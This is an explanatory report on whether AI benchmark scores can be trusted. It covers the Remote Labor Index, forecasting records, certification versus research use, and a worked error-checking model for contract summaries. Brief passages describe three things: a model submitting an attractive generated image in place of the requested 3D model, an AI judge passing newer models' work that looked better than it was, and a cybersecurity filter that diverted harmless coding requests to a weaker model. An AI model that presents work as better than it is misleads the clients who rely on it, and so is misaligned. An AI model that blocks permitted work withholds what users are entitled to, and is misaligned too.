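A family doctor may also see patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis. The Oxford results give no reason to trust it more than one from a web search, at least with 2024 models. The doctor should ask about the symptoms from the beginning, since the patient may not have told the chatbot about the most important one.

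## Whether rapid progress excuses unvalidated scores

People give four separate reasons for not worrying much about validation while AI improves so fast, each with different supporters and evidence. One is that a health service that tests a chatbot on members of the public, as the Oxford team did, may find that the developer has replaced the model before the results are in.

Kwa and colleagues argue that METR's time horizon grows too fast for a constant measurement error to matter much. When a test stops being useful, ARC Prize builds a harder one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too low, which counts against people who discount impressive scores. A policy researcher whom Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *More than Marketing?* said it would be very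 surprising if many current benchmarks were still in use in about five years. If models and tests change that quickly, a careful validation study may be out of date by the time it is published.

### A sixteenfold rise on freelance projects

The best evidence that an imperfect test can still detect large gains comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which grades AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

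The agent gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a model that scored 41.3%. On 240 projects, going from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from 6 projects to about 99 in just over a year.

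The margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so luck can't explain the rise. Constant leniency can't explain it either. If the evaluators had always passed twice as many projects as they should have, the true rate would still have risen from about 1% to 21%.

An error that grows as models improve is harder to rule out. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the actual 3D model was crude. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have passed the work. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but when almost all the work fails, agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time.

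Some of the rise also comes from better software around the models. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. A customer with a simpler setup would probably get worse results.

None of this comes close to offsetting a sixteenfold increase. AI agents did get much better at this kind of work, and a forecaster who ignored the trend because of imperfect grading would have made a serious mistake. The Center for AI Safety goes a little further, saying the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". But the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people, results that take time to appear, such as better search rankings, and work that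 is hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The Oxford study found its worst failures in the kind of exchange between person and model that the index omits.

The results also show that a trend on one measure may not carry over to another. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. So a freelancer can't use METR's doubling time to predict when AI will be able to do a 20-hour project.

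### Forecasters who expected too little

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
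| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
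| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The first three rows, which are forecasts of scores, show that scores rose faster than people expected. They can't show what the scores mean, because scores on a badly contaminated test could also exceed forecasts. The other three rows are better evidence because they concern results outside the tests.

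Mathematics is the clearest case. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that carries a million-dollar reward for each solution. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That doubt about the test's validity was reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong.

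People had other reasons to distrust FrontierMath. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report that OpenAI paid for its creation, that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this secret until the o3 model was announced, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They argue that such arrangements undermine trustworthy evaluation. Even so, anyone who dismissed the rising scores for these reasons would have been unprepared for the proofs of 2026.

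Sceptical predictions were more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. High scores were a good guide to what AI would do in mathematics, but they poorly predicted how soon it would change the economy as a whole.

"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and fairly close on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The large misses were underestimates, as in Todd's review, but forecasters who thought about the right trend could get close.

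The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people questions about the future of AI and had them answer with ranges they were 90% sure were right. The ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that, on one question, at most half of them could be right whatever happened. People this overconfident will often be surprised however AI develops, so their surprise is weak evidence that the scores they discounted were valid.

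Todd blames the early misses on two mistakes. One was assuming that progress might fall back to its slower pace from before 2024. The other was overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. On that reading, the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings, and a forecaster who treated the first as only a 2.5-point gain would have expected far too little progress. But the rule can't hold all the way up the scale, because two more doublings would take the rate past 100%. So forecasters also need to know how much progress a point represents at different parts of the scale.

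Low scores also mislead people. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the original 2.5% as a "Reality Check" for AI enthusiasts. The score accurately described the agents of 2025, but a business that used it to plan for 2027 would have been badly prepared. Although the index is one of the most realistic tests available, even a carefully validated score does not predict how later agents will perform.

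### New tests for old ones

Harder benchmarks have replaced saturated ones, which fits the hope that better tests will soon replace flawed ones. When every leading model scores 95% on a test, developers can't use it to show that their latest model is better, so they have a reason to adopt a harder test.

Researchers have much less reason to replace a test that separates models but measures the wrong thing. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model produces hateful or offensive text. It relies on an automatic scoring service that has known biases and is due to close. Researchers have still adopted it as a standard, and it remains part of larger sets of tests for responsible AI.

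A replacement may also suit different users from the test it replaces. In November 2026 the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They instead chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That choice makes sense for an investor who follows the leading companies, but a town council or an estate agent learns less from GDPx than from the earlier tests. Even within the 11 fields, the overall ranking can mislead a buyer, since Kan and colleagues call the top-ranked model, GPT-6.2 Astra, bad at software engineering.

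New questions don't stop companies from reporting results selectively either. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A customer who chose one of those models could not have expected it to achieve all the advertised scores.

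Replacing benchmarks quickly deals well with saturation, and for a time with leaked questions. It does little to make scores valid, because a new test has no record of predicting results at work. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-Bench Pro and later had to withdraw the recommendation.

### Who pays when a score is wrong

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that defenders and critics of benchmarks are usually talking about different uses of a score. A developer uses a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change made the model better. A hospital or regulator that wants a certificate needs to know whether the model is good enough to trust.

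Using benchmark scores to guide research requires different evidence from using them to certify a model's ability. Scores can guide research if they rank models correctly, even if every score is ten points too high, but certification requires the scores themselves to be accurate. The ImageNet retest showed that a test can rank models correctly and still give inaccurate scores. Koyejo adds that even the ranking can change when some developers train for a test more than others do.

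The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. Developers who follow a misleading benchmark lose a training run, a risk they chose to take. If a medical chatbot is wrongly certified because of its score, the harm falls on patients, who had no part in choosing or checking the test. Koyejo sees the main failure as taking a score from one use and applying it to the other without new evidence, as when a company presents a research benchmark to buyers as proof that its product is ready.

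Regulators are in the hardest position. A company that distrusts a benchmark can test the product with its own staff first. A regulator often has to set a public standard before people use a system, and companies will then optimise for whatever test the standard uses. Regulators' other tools, such as recalls and liability, mostly work after something has gone wrong.

The evidence for the argument from rapid progress mostly shows the direction in which AI abilities are changing. Freelance automation rates, time horizons and FrontierMath scores all rose, and so did the abilities they were supposed to indicate. Forecasters mostly need to know that direction, though when a government acts on a mistaken forecast, other people bear the consequences. A clinic cannot use the same evidence to determine whether this year's model is safe for its patients.

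### When practitioners find benchmarks enough

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States who work with AI how they use benchmark scores. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. In all three groups, those who used benchmarks did so to compare models. For researchers, that comparison was often enough. One said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher", and another said that a method that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published.

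People who had to decide whether to release or regulate a product usually wanted more than current benchmarks offered. A software developer had never seen anyone base a critical decision, such as whether to launch, on a benchmark. A scientist who tested safety features became nervous when colleagues proposed basing such a decision on one. A policy researcher said that benchmarks for policy need to show what a model can do in absolute terms, not only whether it beats another model.

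Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a good result rarely settled whether to launch. This is sensible when a test covers something necessary but not sufficient for the job, as medical exams do.

Benchmarks were enough when they measured the job itself. Speech-recognition developers were satisfied with the word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong, because the system's job is to get words right. An engineer described the opposite case, in which several models score between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. The models are doing very well if lawyers score 60% on the same questions, but none of them is ready if the work requires 99%.

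Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers found some participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and few of them had decided against using benchmarks. Koyejo co-authored the study, so it is not independent support for his distinction.

The interviews partly weaken the reply to the argument from rapid progress. That reply depends on the assumption that practitioners rely on published scores because they can't test models themselves. Most of the interviewees could, and several had built their own tests because they distrusted the public ones. A venture capitalist said public benchmarking had "become like propaganda". A family doctor or a small law firm has fewer ways to check, and the study doesn't show how such users decide. Branford and Kraft argue that prominent benchmarks mislead the public about how human-like AI is, but they did not measure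 what users believe.

### How a better model can leave more mistakes

A model's level of accuracy matters even when every new model is better than the last. For example, an office might use a model to summarize 1,000 contracts. If the model gets 80% of the summaries right, 200 contain an error. If staff check every summary and catch 90% of the errors, 20 remain.

The office then switches to a model that is right 95% of the time, and staff relax and check only one summary in five, chosen at random. The new model makes only 50 errors, but just 10 are in the summaries that staff check. They catch nine, so 41 remain, twice as many as before.

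In general, if a is the model's accuracy, c the share of outputs that staff check and d the share of errors they catch when they check,

errors left = 1,000 × (1 − a) × (1 − c × d)

The result depends mainly on a guess that staff would check much less. If they still checked everything, only five errors would remain. They would need to check about two-thirds of the new model's summaries to keep the number of errors at 20.

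The example also assumes that staff choose which summaries to check at random. If they could tell which summaries were risky, and the 20% they checked contained 40 of the 50 errors, they would catch 36 and leave 14. The example further assumes that errors are equally easy to spot in both models' work, but a better model may make subtler ones. If staff caught only half of them, 25 would remain even if they checked every summary.

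Checking less can still be the right decision. Staff had to read between five and six of the old model's summaries to catch one error, and they have to read about 22 of the new model's. If a missed error costs the office less than paying staff to read 22 summaries, checking everything is a waste. That may well be true of typing errors, but a missed liability clause will cost far more.

But to make this choice, the office has to know how accurate the model is on the office's own contracts. Suppose the office relies on a benchmark score of 95%, but the model is only 80% accurate on these contracts.

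| Accuracy on the office's contracts | Share checked | Errors made | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | all | 200 | 20 |
| 95% | all | 50 | 5 |
| 95% | one in five | 50 | 41 |
| 80%, but staff believe 95% | one in five | 200 | 164 |

The last row shows the danger of an unvalidated score. Rapid progress will eventually reduce this danger. If the office still checked one summary in five, a model that was right 97.6% of the time would bring the errors back to 20. But a better model does not help the clients whose contracts the office has already summarised.

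The office could easily discover the problem by counting the errors staff catch in the 200 summaries they check. Staff would expect to catch about nine if the model were 95% accurate and about 36 if it were 80% accurate. Counting is safer than relying on impressions, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Can validation keep up?

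Defenders of quick, rough measurement can still object that critics ask for the impossible. The Oxford study's models were out of date before the paper appeared. A product can even change while keeping its name. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's score on a software test fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%, when Anthropic re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. The filter sent the requests it blocked, including some harmless coding requests, to a weaker model. Careful test results from the June version would have been out of date for programming, though the scores on other professional tasks hardly changed.

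The objection is strong against anyone who demands a long controlled trial of every version, but practitioners have other options, some of which take only days.

A pilot tests the product on the user's own work before the user depends on it. It avoids most of the guesswork about whether a benchmark resembles the job, and it can be quick. Epoch AI tried six models on its own tasks, and Hong published the results in the same month that the two strongest models came out. But a pilot can miss rare errors. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 tasks, its true error rate could still be about 3%, which is too high for drug doses. A busy practice may also have no staff to spare for a pilot.

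Monitoring after release covers far more cases, so it can find those rare errors, and it can also detect a change like the one to Fable 5. But people are already relying on the product while the evidence comes in. Monitoring also works only if someone finds out that an answer was wrong. A programmer learns that code has failed when a program crashes, but a chatbot's developer may never hear about a patient who stayed at home on its advice. Monitoring therefore works best where mistakes are found soon and can be undone.

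The cheapest option would be to validate a test once and reuse the result for later models. The Center for AI Safety tried something like this on the Remote Labor Index, where human grading is expensive. It built an AI judge that opens the finished work and decides whether a client would accept it. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the judge's pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human graders', then used the judge on two newer models.

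| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, but it overstated the new models' pass rates by a factor of two to three. It had become miscalibrated within a generation or so of models, probably because the newer ones produced work that looked better than it was and the judge could not operate the professional software well enough to notice. A developer could still use it to compare two versions of an agent. But a client who read 18.8% as the chance of getting usable work would be misled, because more than half of the work the judge approved was unusable, even assuming that it never rejected usable work.

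Some human grading of each new version would fix much of this. The judge passed about 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 projects. If people reviewed only those, they would find most of the inflation with less than a fifth of the usual grading. They would also need to check a sample of the rejected projects for good work the judge had missed.

A study's design can be reused after its results are out of date. The Oxford team's ten scenarios and its comparison with ordinary home methods would work as well for a 2027 chatbot as for GPT-4o, without doctors having to write new cases. A policy researcher who doubted that current benchmarks would last told Hardy and colleagues that having people interact with a model was "more or less the only thing" that a new type of model doesn't invalidate. The researcher meant informal testing, which is hard to compare between models, but the point applies at least as well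 to a repeatable trial.

### What each side concedes

People who stress the pace of progress accept much of the criticism. The Center for AI Safety says that human judges remain necessary and that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displays would be acceptable as finished work. METR warns users not to read too much into its time horizons. Todd grants that faster progress has not yet had large effects on employment.

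The critics concede that benchmarks are useful and that nobody has a full substitute. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that researchers keep using them partly for lack of a better alternative. Hardy and colleagues accept that no test can match real use completely. Koyejo says that certificates exist in narrow, regulated fields such as aviation and medical devices, but that "we mostly do not yet know how to build" one for open-ended AI systems.

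That last admission lends some support to the charge of asking for the impossible. If regulators required a certificate that nobody can yet produce, they would block useful systems too. The two sides still disagree about who should bear the risk in the meantime. If a high score is enough for release, users bear it. Koyejo mentions that regulators could instead keep a system's use controlled and reversible. For example, a hospital could let a diagnostic model advise on a limited group of patients, have a doctor record an opinion before seeing the model's, and stop using the model if its errors exceeded a limit set in advance.
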